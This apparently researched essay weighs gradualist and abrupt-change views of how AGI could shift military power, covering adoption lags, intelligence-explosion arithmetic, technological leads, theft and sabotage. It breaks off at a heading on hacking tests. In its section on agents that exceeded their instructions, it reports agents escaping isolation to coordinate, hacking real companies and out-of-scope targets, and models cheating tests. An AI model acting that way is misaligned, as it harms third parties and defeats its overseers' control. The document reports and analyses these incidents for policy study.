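Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. As a test, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But Jason Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI write in *AI and International Security* that AI forecasts world events about as accurately as experts, which is close to the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor set. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could object, as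 they did to an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly.

### How the frame fixes the forecast

If AI is a tool and a laboratory releases a much better model, an armed service must first decide that it wants the model. Horowitz told Schneider that, at best, the money for a technology arrives about two years after a service decides to invest in it. Someone then has to build an application, test it, train people to use it and rewrite doctrine, the official guidance on how the force fights. None of these steps would speed up in proportion to the model's improvement.

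Joshi reported that the Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that air forces underestimate how quickly the AI will improve, but thinks they may be right about how long it takes to design and field an aircraft. The software could be ready years before there is a plane to put it in. Richard Danzig made the same point to Pruet and colleagues, likening a military that has AI it cannot yet use to someone served a feast with his jaw wired shut.

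Some tools spread quickly, though. Joshi said people can learn to fly a drone with AI guidance in about 30 minutes, because the software replaces a skill that used to take long practice. Viewing AI as a tool implies long delays mainly where an army has to reorganize to benefit from it.

A forecast that treats AI as a workforce starts instead from the amount of work it can do each year, and has no term for training, doctrine or procurement. Once one system can do an engineer's job, adding another engineer requires only the computing power to run another copy with the same knowledge. The work done per year is then roughly the number of copies, times their speed relative to a person, times the share of their output that is useful. A million copies working at ten times human speed, with half their output useful, would do five million person-years of work every year. Doubling the number of computers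 would double that, and so would a technical advance that halved the computing power each copy needs.

Very little AI output may be useful. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States can already generate several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They say this has not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models are not yet good enough or because people have not found out how to use so much output. If the models are the problem, a better one could change the situation quickly. If people have yet to learn how to use the output, the change depends on adoption, as Horowitz would expect. Pruet and colleagues also suggest that governments track "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can sustain AI output of a given quality. This statistic would matter much more if AI is a workforce than if Danzig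 is right.

### An AI that runs a theater's logistics

An AI might manage fuel, ammunition and spare parts for a theater, the whole region in which a war is fought. A gradualist would expect the existing logistics staff to use it to help them make decisions. First, technicians would have to connect databases that cannot exchange data. Officers would have to learn when to overrule the AI, and somebody would have to settle who is responsible if it sends the last fuel convoy to the wrong brigade. Some units would benefit within months and others after years.

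An abrupt-change theorist would imagine thousands of copies of an AI planner, one for every depot, ship and convoy, revising the whole plan each minute. Pruet and colleagues explain why the effect might be sudden. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge the consequences, given limited time, computing power and information. Some moves are traps that look good until a planner looks far enough ahead, and Pruet and colleagues name logistics reconfigurations as a classic case. Suppose an enemy leaves a port lightly defended. Taking it shortens the supply line, but ten decisions later everything depends on one bridge within range of the enemy's artillery. A staff that can see eight decisions ahead would take the port, while one that can see twelve would leave it alone and could set similar traps for its opponent. Going from nine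 decisions to ten would matter more here than going from three to nine, because the trap only becomes visible at ten.

This is a good argument that steady growth in computing power could produce a jump in military results. It is weaker where information is poor, since more computing power adds little depth if nobody knows whether a bridge is still standing. Even with better planning, trucks still have to move the supplies. If a resupply operation takes five days to plan and 25 days to carry out, instant planning saves a sixth of the time. The AI might save more by finding better routes or idle vehicles, but extra copies of it cannot physically move supplies.

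Even the thousands of copies would need access to the databases and authority to issue orders, and people would have to grant both. An army would therefore have to decide at least once to adopt an AI workforce. People who expect abrupt change can answer that one decision might admit the entire workforce, whereas a tool needs a new decision for each use. The two views therefore differ here mostly over how much authority a command would hand over at once, and how soon.

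### Autonomy, staff replacement and goals

Zweibelson opens his article with a scenario in which an American AGI begs the country's leaders to give it control of all defense systems. They agree, and within 12 hours a Chinese AGI responds and the two destroy each other, along with most modern technology. The scenario combines three claims, any of which could be true without the other two: AI can act without supervision, it can do the work of a national security staff, and it has goals that its owners did not choose.

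An AI system can act autonomously without replacing any staff officers, as a drone does when it finds its own way to a target. A system that drafts every order for a general to sign may replace most of a staff with very little autonomy. A mediocre agent that cheats on its tests has departed from its developer's intentions, even if it is no use to an army.

The abrupt-change view depends on AI replacing staff, especially the scientists and engineers who design weapons, because its second premise is that AGI greatly speeds up research. The AI must also work with considerable autonomy. If one person can check the work of only ten agents, a million agents require 100,000 supervisors, and the number of qualified people again limits the pace. The extinction doctrine involves AI with goals of its own, but the abrupt-change view does not require them. Such goals would undermine the dominance doctrine,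 because a state gains no lead from a workforce that won't obey it.

Showing that AI can replace staff is also harder than it looks. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step plan without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), if errors are independent and nobody catches them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

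Not everyone who sees AI as a tool denies that it will do staff work. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees systems that chief executives could defer to on most big decisions, and reasonably asks how normal such a technology would be. Another post, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual early effects would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses 2024 adoption figures to predict the pace of change in the 2030s.

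Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for slow change applies to organizations that have to rebuild their work around AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they make the more important concession that an attacker can do harm without this rebuilding. They were thinking mostly of terrorists and criminals, but a small military hacking unit is in much the same position. Treating AI as a tool that armies adopt therefore fits an army's supply system better than its cyber operations.

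### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability, an incident OpenAI described in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In September, according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an OpenAI model had attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to, though only in simulation and with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

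On the actor view, these are early cases of AI behaving as Bostrom predicted. The agents organized themselves and attacked a company without being told to do either. If systems do this to get through a test, they might also do it in a war, where they would have better access and more to gain.

The reply is that these were failures of testing, since the developers had asked the agents to hack something and had not confined them properly, and that getting past a company's defenses is very far from planning a military campaign. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Jonathan Panter and a co-author make a similar argument about studies in which language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. They say the studies did not resemble responsible use, and that in their own experiment simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced escalation. It is less clear that such an instruction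 would have restrained agents that were already working around the limits of their test.

The reply is strongest on goals. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, which suggests excessive pursuit of an assigned task more than an ambition of their own. The reply casts much less doubt on autonomy, because Hugging Face was a real company and hundreds of agents coordinated without human direction. The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI can replace a military staff. The point about safeguards may also be less reassuring for armed forces than for the public, since a military that wanted AI for offensive hacking would presumably switch off the filters that block it.

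Narayanan and Kapoor predict that owners will shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves, and that no one will trust it with major tasks until it has proved reliable on minor ones. OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks that summer. Commanders who read the reports have good reason to keep such agents away from ammunition orders, which would lengthen the adoption lag. But Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if a person has to approve every action, the person often approves without real scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. An army that requires such approval could therefore lose ground to a less careful enemy.

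## Whether gradualism survives if AGI arrives before 2030

Gradualists, who expect AI to change the military balance slowly, may believe either that AGI is decades away or that it would take decades to change armies even if a laboratory finished it next year. Both beliefs lead to the same forecast for 2035, but early AGI would refute only the first. Since the median respondent in the IST survey expects AGI in 2032, gradualists increasingly have to rely on the second.

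### Two beliefs behind one forecast

The chance of abrupt change can be written as a product, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(abrupt change) = P(AGI before 2030) × P(decisive advantage | AGI before 2030)

The second factor needs a time limit, so here it means the chance that the leading state gains a decisive military advantage within five years of AGI. The formula also assumes that nobody gains such an advantage without AGI, which most people on both sides would probably accept.

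Suppose, using invented numbers, that an abrupt-change theorist puts both factors at 0.5, while a gradualist puts the first at 0.15 and the second at 0.05. Multiplying the factors gives the theorist a 25 percent chance of abrupt change and the gradualist a 0.75 percent chance, a 33-fold difference. The table shows how each person's estimate changes if they adopt one of the other's numbers.

| | Decisive advantage given AGI: 0.05 | Decisive advantage given AGI: 0.5 |
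|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030: 0.15 | 0.75% (the gradualist) | 7.5% |
| AGI before 2030: 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% (the abrupt-change theorist) |

The gradualist's estimate rises to 2.5 percent if they accept the other side's date for AGI, and to 7.5 percent if they instead keep the late date but accept the other side's view of what AGI would do. With these numbers, the date accounts for a factor of about three and the effect of AGI for a factor of ten, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the gradualist were persuaded that AGI is close.

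Other numbers would reverse this. A gradualist might give AGI only a 2 percent chance of arriving early, but a 30 percent chance of proving decisive if it did. This gradualist's forecast would start at 0.6 percent and jump to 15 percent on accepting the early date. The two gradualists start with almost the same forecast, so a reader who sees only that forecast cannot tell which of them would abandon it after a breakthrough.

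The same puzzle appears in financial markets. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, who looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by about a point, so the growth that some AI executives talk about would put them near 10 percent. Rates have risen since 2021 but are still far below that. Investors may think AGI is far off, or they may think it is close but will add little to growth, and the rates alone don't show which.

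How quickly AGI changes military power may also depend on when it arrives. AGI in 2029 would reach armed forces much like today's, while by 2050 those forces would have spent a generation adapting to less capable AI. A gradualist who has estimated the speed of change only for 2050 can't simply reuse that estimate for 2029.

### What gradualists expect if AGI comes early

Fearon's forecast hardly depends on when AGI arrives. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" to cover superintelligence too, so he addresses Aschenbrenner's actual claim. In his example, even if an AGI had brilliant ideas about drone swarms, people would still have to turn them into factories and production processes, then make thousands more decisions before a military could use the result. Those people would want different things, and each would know things the others did not. Fearon does think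 early AGI would be more destabilizing, because governments might panic and malicious users might get hold of it before anyone had regulated access.

Weisiger, whose gradualist forecast already assumes AGI, argues that much of the advantage of machine speed would be available well before AGI, so a state close to building it would not be far behind one that had it. He adds that even a perfect intelligence often loses to an opponent who avoids being predictable. Germany conquered France in 1940 because French and British generals failed to see in time that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. An AGI might have identified Germany's best gamble, but that plan could still have failed.

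This second argument has a limit, because unpredictability protects a commander much less from an opponent whose AI has designed better equipment than from a cleverer opponent with similar equipment. If a general tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to attack along, no enemy can guess the road correctly more than half the time, however intelligent it is. But an enemy with enough cheap drones can cover both roads.

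Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay from AI as Normal Technology. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI should change nobody's plans, because adoption would still take decades. They concede that if AI can improve itself without limit, which they doubt, there might be "some discontinuities in impact" even while most adoption stays slow. A single discontinuity in an important military capability could be enough to make a gradualist forecast of military power wrong.

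Other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues would have to revise their dates. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to integrate it. AGI in 2028 would move his forecast earlier but would not shorten the time needed for integration. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so early arrival would surprise her more. She might also welcome it, since she argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when states can misjudge how far their rivals have come. She thinks a fast transition could be safer, provided governments can observe one another's progress.

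Horowitz's answer depends on the application. He told Schneider that the military value of ten thousand tireless Einsteins is "a question of timeframe and use cases". For example, he thinks people would try to use AGI to coordinate large numbers of uncrewed submarines, which is difficult because radio waves hardly penetrate water. Success would matter a great deal. But Horowitz does not know whether military returns rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. He thinks bureaucracy and budgets could delay autonomous combat aircraft until 2040, even with better manufacturing. He was careful not to say that Amodei is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

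Lavelle forecasts the largest change, with AGI cutting the time military innovation takes to weeks. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he names some of the same physical obstacles that appear in Fearon's chapter, but the two disagree about how fast a country that had prepared for AGI could overcome them.

### Whether AGI would shorten the lag itself

Lavelle observes that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step of developing a weapon. This supports the abrupt-change side's best answer to gradualism. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and armies took years to learn to use new weapons, when every engineer, programmer and instructor was a person who took some twenty years to raise and educate. If AGI makes that kind of labor abundant, those delays reflected a shortage that no longer exists.

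In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, "AI 2027" agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Both sides therefore predict slow adoption in 2026, so seeing it gives neither a reason to change its view.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI's progress is limited because it often has to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organizations. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether better AI could instead learn where data is easy to collect and apply that knowledge elsewhere. The answer matters especially to armies because they seldom fight the wars they prepare for. An AI trained in simulations and commercial logistics might be useful on the first day of a war if Cotra's suggestion is right, but would have to learn much of the job during the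 war if Narayanan is right.

A commenter on *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, booked a tennis court in one demonstration, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6, moved Halperin's old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A company's demonstration is much weaker evidence than routine use, so Narayanan can fairly say that no assistant has met his condition yet, though it no longer looks remote.

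How much AGI could shorten the adoption lag depends on what causes the lag. Some of it is intellectual work, such as designing a weapon, writing its software, drafting doctrine and analyzing test results. AGI would shorten this part the most, especially if many copies could work at once. Some of it is physical work by technicians, who have to synthesize materials, machine parts and fly prototypes. The rest is the time it takes for legislators to approve the money, officials to certify that the weapon is safe, and commanders to become willing to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI, however intelligent, cannot do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people.

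Suppose a hypothetical weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, with five spent on thinking, three on physical work, and two on legal approval and building trust. If AGI does the thinking ten times faster, the total falls to five and a half years (0.5 + 3 + 2). Even at a thousand times faster, the total is slightly over five. To cut the lag from years to months, AGI would also have to shorten the other two parts.

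AGI might reduce the need for testing and field reports to some extent. Engineers fly prototypes partly because they cannot predict exactly how an aircraft will behave, and an AI that predicted better would need fewer flights. Early in the Second World War, the P-51 Mustang had poor range and performed badly at altitude. Pilots reported this, and engineers fitted the Merlin engine that made it a success. A good enough designer might have chosen that engine at the start. Lavelle uses the story to argue that even AGI would need a constant supply of reports from the field, because the enemy keeps changing tactics. He is right about tactics, but engineers could have worked out beforehand some of what they now learn from the field.

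Trust is harder to speed up. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy would look for, which gives commanders a good reason to insist on a long trial. Even Brundage, whose forecast is 2027, thinks there may be demand for a human in the loop long after that.

Fearon argues that no intelligence, however advanced, could eliminate all of the delay. He cites Arrow's theorem, which states that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that there is no dictator. But a general can order their preferred plan, so a military command comes much closer to having a dictator than an electorate does. The theorem applies better to the legislature that funds the plan.

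Gradualists who apply the historical lags unchanged to a world with AGI therefore probably underestimate the speed of change. But halving a ten-year lag is not enough to support the abrupt-change view, because a leader that needed five and a half years to field a weapon could still lose a two-year lead before fielding it.

### Whether AGI will have a date at all

Narayanan and Kapoor share Horowitz's objection to giving AGI a date, and they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody at the first nuclear test could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such clear arrival or immediate effect from AGI, so people could identify it only in retrospect. They also warn that AI companies would have enormous incentives to announce it.

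The argument over GPT-6 Astra went much as they predicted. When the model launched on September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Days earlier, according to the Hindustan Times, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

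Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra, announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived. In March, Roytburg reports, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that test in September. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus judged that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Brundage, which include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The consultancy Forrester took a third position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and complained that several of Marcus's requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

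Test results did not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI's rivals could not use, but 62.7 percent in the standard setup. The first setup let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The test's organizers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the real world is much more open-ended than their puzzles. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that Brockman conceded in an interview that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined never came.

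If Huang is right, the first factor in the formula is already 1, and a month later no army has a decisive advantage. That would be weak support for gradualism, because it depends on a loose definition of AGI. A strict definition has the opposite problem. METR's *AGI* quotes one from 1997, which arose in the context of international security and requires AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. By the time a system had demonstrably met that standard, armed forces would have done much of the work of adopting it, so AGI would arrive later but its effects would follow sooner. Changing the definition therefore raises one factor and lowers the other, and two people who agree about the chance of abrupt change can still seem to disagree about both factors.

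People who expect abrupt change can avoid this by naming the development they think matters. Helen Toner (2026), who writes about AI policy, recommends doing so to anyone predicting a sudden change, and suggests fully automated AI research as one possible milestone. Automated research would fit the formula better than AGI does, because it is supposed to start an intelligence explosion. It is also close to the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They want governments to have early warning of self-improving AI, and they point out that it could arrive well before or well after anything people agree to call AGI.

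## How a short lead in AI could become a long lead in weapons

Automated AI research, Toner's suggested milestone, matters to the military balance because it could stretch a small lead into a large one. Two countries a few months apart in AI would have much the same weapons today. But if AI made research ten times faster, each of those months would bring ten months' worth of discoveries. The arithmetic is simple:

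technological lead = calendar lead × research speed-up

The calendar lead is the time a rival needs to reach where the leader is today, and the speed-up is the new pace of research divided by the ordinary pace. A country that is 24 months ahead and does research at ten times the ordinary pace gains a technological lead of 240 months, or 20 years. At the same pace, a 4-month lead becomes 40 months, or just over three years.

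Aschenbrenner doesn't write this formula down in Situational Awareness, but his figures fit it. He predicts that military technology will advance more than ten times faster than usual. He imagines an army that goes from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, gets supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and has stealth a couple of years after that. He puts the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years, and at ten times the ordinary pace, that much progress would take only two or three calendar years.

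Other people use the tenfold figure too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI experts may not know how fast a missile range can run tests, so the survey is better evidence of what AI researchers expect than of what weapons laboratories could do.

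The 20-year lead also takes time to appear. If the rival follows the same path two years behind, it trails by two years of technology on the day the leader's research speeds up. Six months later it trails by six and a half years. The gap reaches the full 20 years only after 24 months, when the rival's own research speeds up. It then stays at 20 years of ordinary research, although the rival makes each discovery two calendar years after the leader.

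### Why AI progress might accelerate

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months might be enough to disarm a nuclear power because he expects the speed-up to keep growing, so that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. A fixed tenfold speed-up would turn that lead into three years of better technology, which would help an army but would hardly let it do that.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought modeled this process in 2025. Their model starts when AI does all the research on AI software, and it keeps the number of chips fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who then improve the software again. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

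Which of these effects is stronger depends on r, the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the examples of r = 1, where doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and r = 2, where it quadruples efficiency.

When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the automated workforce, so the next one takes the same amount of time and progress is steadily exponential. When r is above 1, the work grows by less than the workforce, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. When r is below 1, the work grows by more than the workforce, so progress slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the accelerating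 and slowing outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

The table uses a simple version of the model in which the first doubling takes six months. This version leaves out the inefficiency of having many researchers work in parallel, which Davidson and Houlden include in their fuller version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
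|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | Just under 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 20 months |

The value of r also determines how much of an advantage a 4-month lead gives. With r at 1, a rival four months behind always has software about 63 percent as efficient as the leader's. With r at 2, the rival would have completed only four doublings when the leader finished its tenth, and the leader's software would be about 50 times as efficient. But if software then reached its limit, the rival would draw level four months later. Davidson and Houlden therefore include the distance to software's limits in their model, along with the initial speed-up and r.

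Limits on computing power could end the acceleration earlier. Automated researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same scarce chips as the researchers. If a million automated researchers have chips for only a few thousand experiments at a time, most will be waiting. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of its products. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive.

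Cunningham and colleagues also explain how AI progress could speed up sharply and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Further improvements to it save almost nothing, so progress then depends on the other one. Some parts of the work also have a limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

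### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues disagree, because automating research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate if ideas become harder to find fast enough. They ask whether AI is yet strong enough to keep accelerating its own progress without more chips or human staff.

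They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return to research (the same quantity as r) at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the effective research effort, so each point must add at least 15 percent. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

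This suggests that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the margin is not large compared with the uncertainty. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also lists a more recent estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which the current estimate would exceed. The threshold might also need to be higher, because it rises with faster growth in research effort, and effort has probably grown faster than the paper assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper describes its calculation as rough and doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the contribution of each point has been rising.

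Most of the evidence on how much AI helps researchers is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at roughly four times. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues say the upward trend is clear but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. They want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI, and ideally to give randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips and compare the results.

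A country could benefit from faster research even without a self-sustaining loop, since the lead formula requires only that research speed up. If research ran at twice the ordinary pace, a 24-month lead would equal four years of ordinary progress, and a 4-month lead would equal eight months. Four years is a useful advantage, but far smaller than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. The abrupt-change view therefore depends on AI becoming much more useful to researchers than most of them say it is now.

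### Whether rivals stay behind

If research is running at ten times the ordinary pace, every month a rival gains on the leader cuts the leader's technological lead by ten months. Rivals can gain ground legally by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, and downloading models whose developers release the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If openly released models are four months behind the best private ones, a country with enough chips to use them could stay within about three years of the leader's technology at that pace. But a lag measured while companies are selling their best models to the public might not stay that short during an intelligence explosion, because the leader could keep its newest systems for its own research and release nothing.

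Theft would be harder for the leader to prevent. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could compete if it outbuilt the United States and stole its algorithms. He thought China's chips were good enough, and noted that it had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He expected that within a few years the American lead in algorithms would be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and feared that China would steal it. A thief who took the weights of an automated researcher could run copies at once, without the time and many chips needed to train a model from stolen algorithms. Aschenbrenner worried that a less cautious China could then reach superintelligence first.

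Even with stolen weights, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. It would immediately start to fall behind again, so it would have to keep stealing. A spy who delivered the leader's newest model every two months could hold the gap in AI to two months, but with technology advancing at ten times the ordinary pace, that gap would equal 20 months of ordinary progress. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. It probably would if the thief also had plenty of chips, as Aschenbrenner expects China to.

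A rival could also try to slow the leader down. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, list what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

- The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, because rivals with projects of their own can keep up with gradual improvement.
- Rivals must not stop the project before it produces the advantage, whether by threats or by force.
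- Superintelligence must be able to undermine nuclear deterrents.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that this makes racing to build it reckless. A rival that expects superintelligence to leave it defenseless has a strong reason to attack data centers or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid this danger if the rival did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. But a rival's failure to understand the stakes would contradict the assumptions behind the race, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. For the rival to think it could win, the race would have to be close, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a "healthy lead," and the further ahead the leader gets, the less reason its rival has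 to wait.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The lead formula shows why sabotage could be tempting even if it only caused delay. If the leader's research were running at ten times the ordinary pace, an attack that stopped it for three months would set the leader back by two and a half years of ordinary progress. It would also erase most of a 4-month lead, but only an eighth of a 24-month one.

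Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think a government might run that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A slow explosion would give rivals time to notice and react, while a fast one would give the leader a larger lead and might be over before rivals had decided what to do.

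The leader may also choose to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might need to spend six months in the middle of the explosion making sure its AI was safe. A country with a 24-month lead could do this and still be 15 years ahead in technology. A country with a 4-month lead would be two months behind by the end of the pause, unless its rival had paused too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control is greatest when capabilities grow extremely fast. Such growth is also their first condition for a decisive advantage, so the pause would be most necessary when the lead was worth most.

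### From discoveries to weapons in the field

Most of the evidence for a speed-up concerns AI research, while a lead in weapons depends on the pace of weapons research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones accelerating too. AI is well suited to improving algorithms because a computer can often check cheaply whether a new program is better, while checking whether a new torpedo works is much more expensive. A country could therefore double its AI's efficiency every few months while its torpedo research ran at only twice the ordinary pace. A 24-month lead would then give it torpedoes only four years more advanced than its rival's.

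If both militaries adopt AI slowly, the leader's advantage is delayed but not cancelled, as gradualists sometimes assume it would be. Suppose one country's laboratories are two years ahead and both armies take ten years to field what their laboratories invent. The leader still fields each new weapon two years before its rival. The rival can narrow the gap during those ten years, for example by stealing designs or getting weapons to its troops faster. Designs are much easier to steal than a fleet of ships, so a technological lead is most vulnerable while it exists only in a laboratory. Horowitz's concern about China is that it may adopt new weapons faster.

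An army also cannot replace its equipment as quickly as a laboratory could improve the designs. If it replaces a fifteenth of its equipment each year, it will have replaced only about 13 percent two years after its research speeds up, even if every new design goes into production immediately. A rival that attacked then would face a few extraordinary weapons among many ordinary ones. If a weapon takes five years to build, its design will be behind by what would ordinarily be 50 years of research when it leaves the factory. Commanders will have to decide repeatedly whether to build the current design or wait for a better one. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply along with the discoveries.

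The two-year lead could still produce a decisive force if the few new weapons were powerful enough, or if the leading side could make them quickly and cheaply. Aschenbrenner seems to rely on this when he argues that a lead of only months could be decisive. His examples are hacking that shuts down an enemy's military, limited drone swarms that threaten the enemy's leaders, and engineered diseases. All of these would need far less new equipment than a rebuilt army.

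## Whether superhuman software alone could win a war

A country that built superintelligence would start with the ships, missiles and satellites it already owned. If better software could win a war with those, slow factories would matter much less, and a lead of months might be enough. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives three examples of how such a short lead could be decisive: superhuman hacking, drones and pathogens. But only hacking needs software alone, because someone would still have to build the drones and grow the pathogens.

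The claim at issue is that an AI could disable or coerce a major power without any new hardware. Disabling a country means stopping its armed forces from fighting for long enough to decide the outcome. Coercing it means getting its leaders to give in because they fear something worse. In the strict version of the claim, the AI does this without anyone firing a shot. In a weaker version, it also directs the forces its side already has. The four proposed methods are cyberattack, better intelligence and targeting, better command decisions, and persuasion.

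### What the 2026 hacking tests measured

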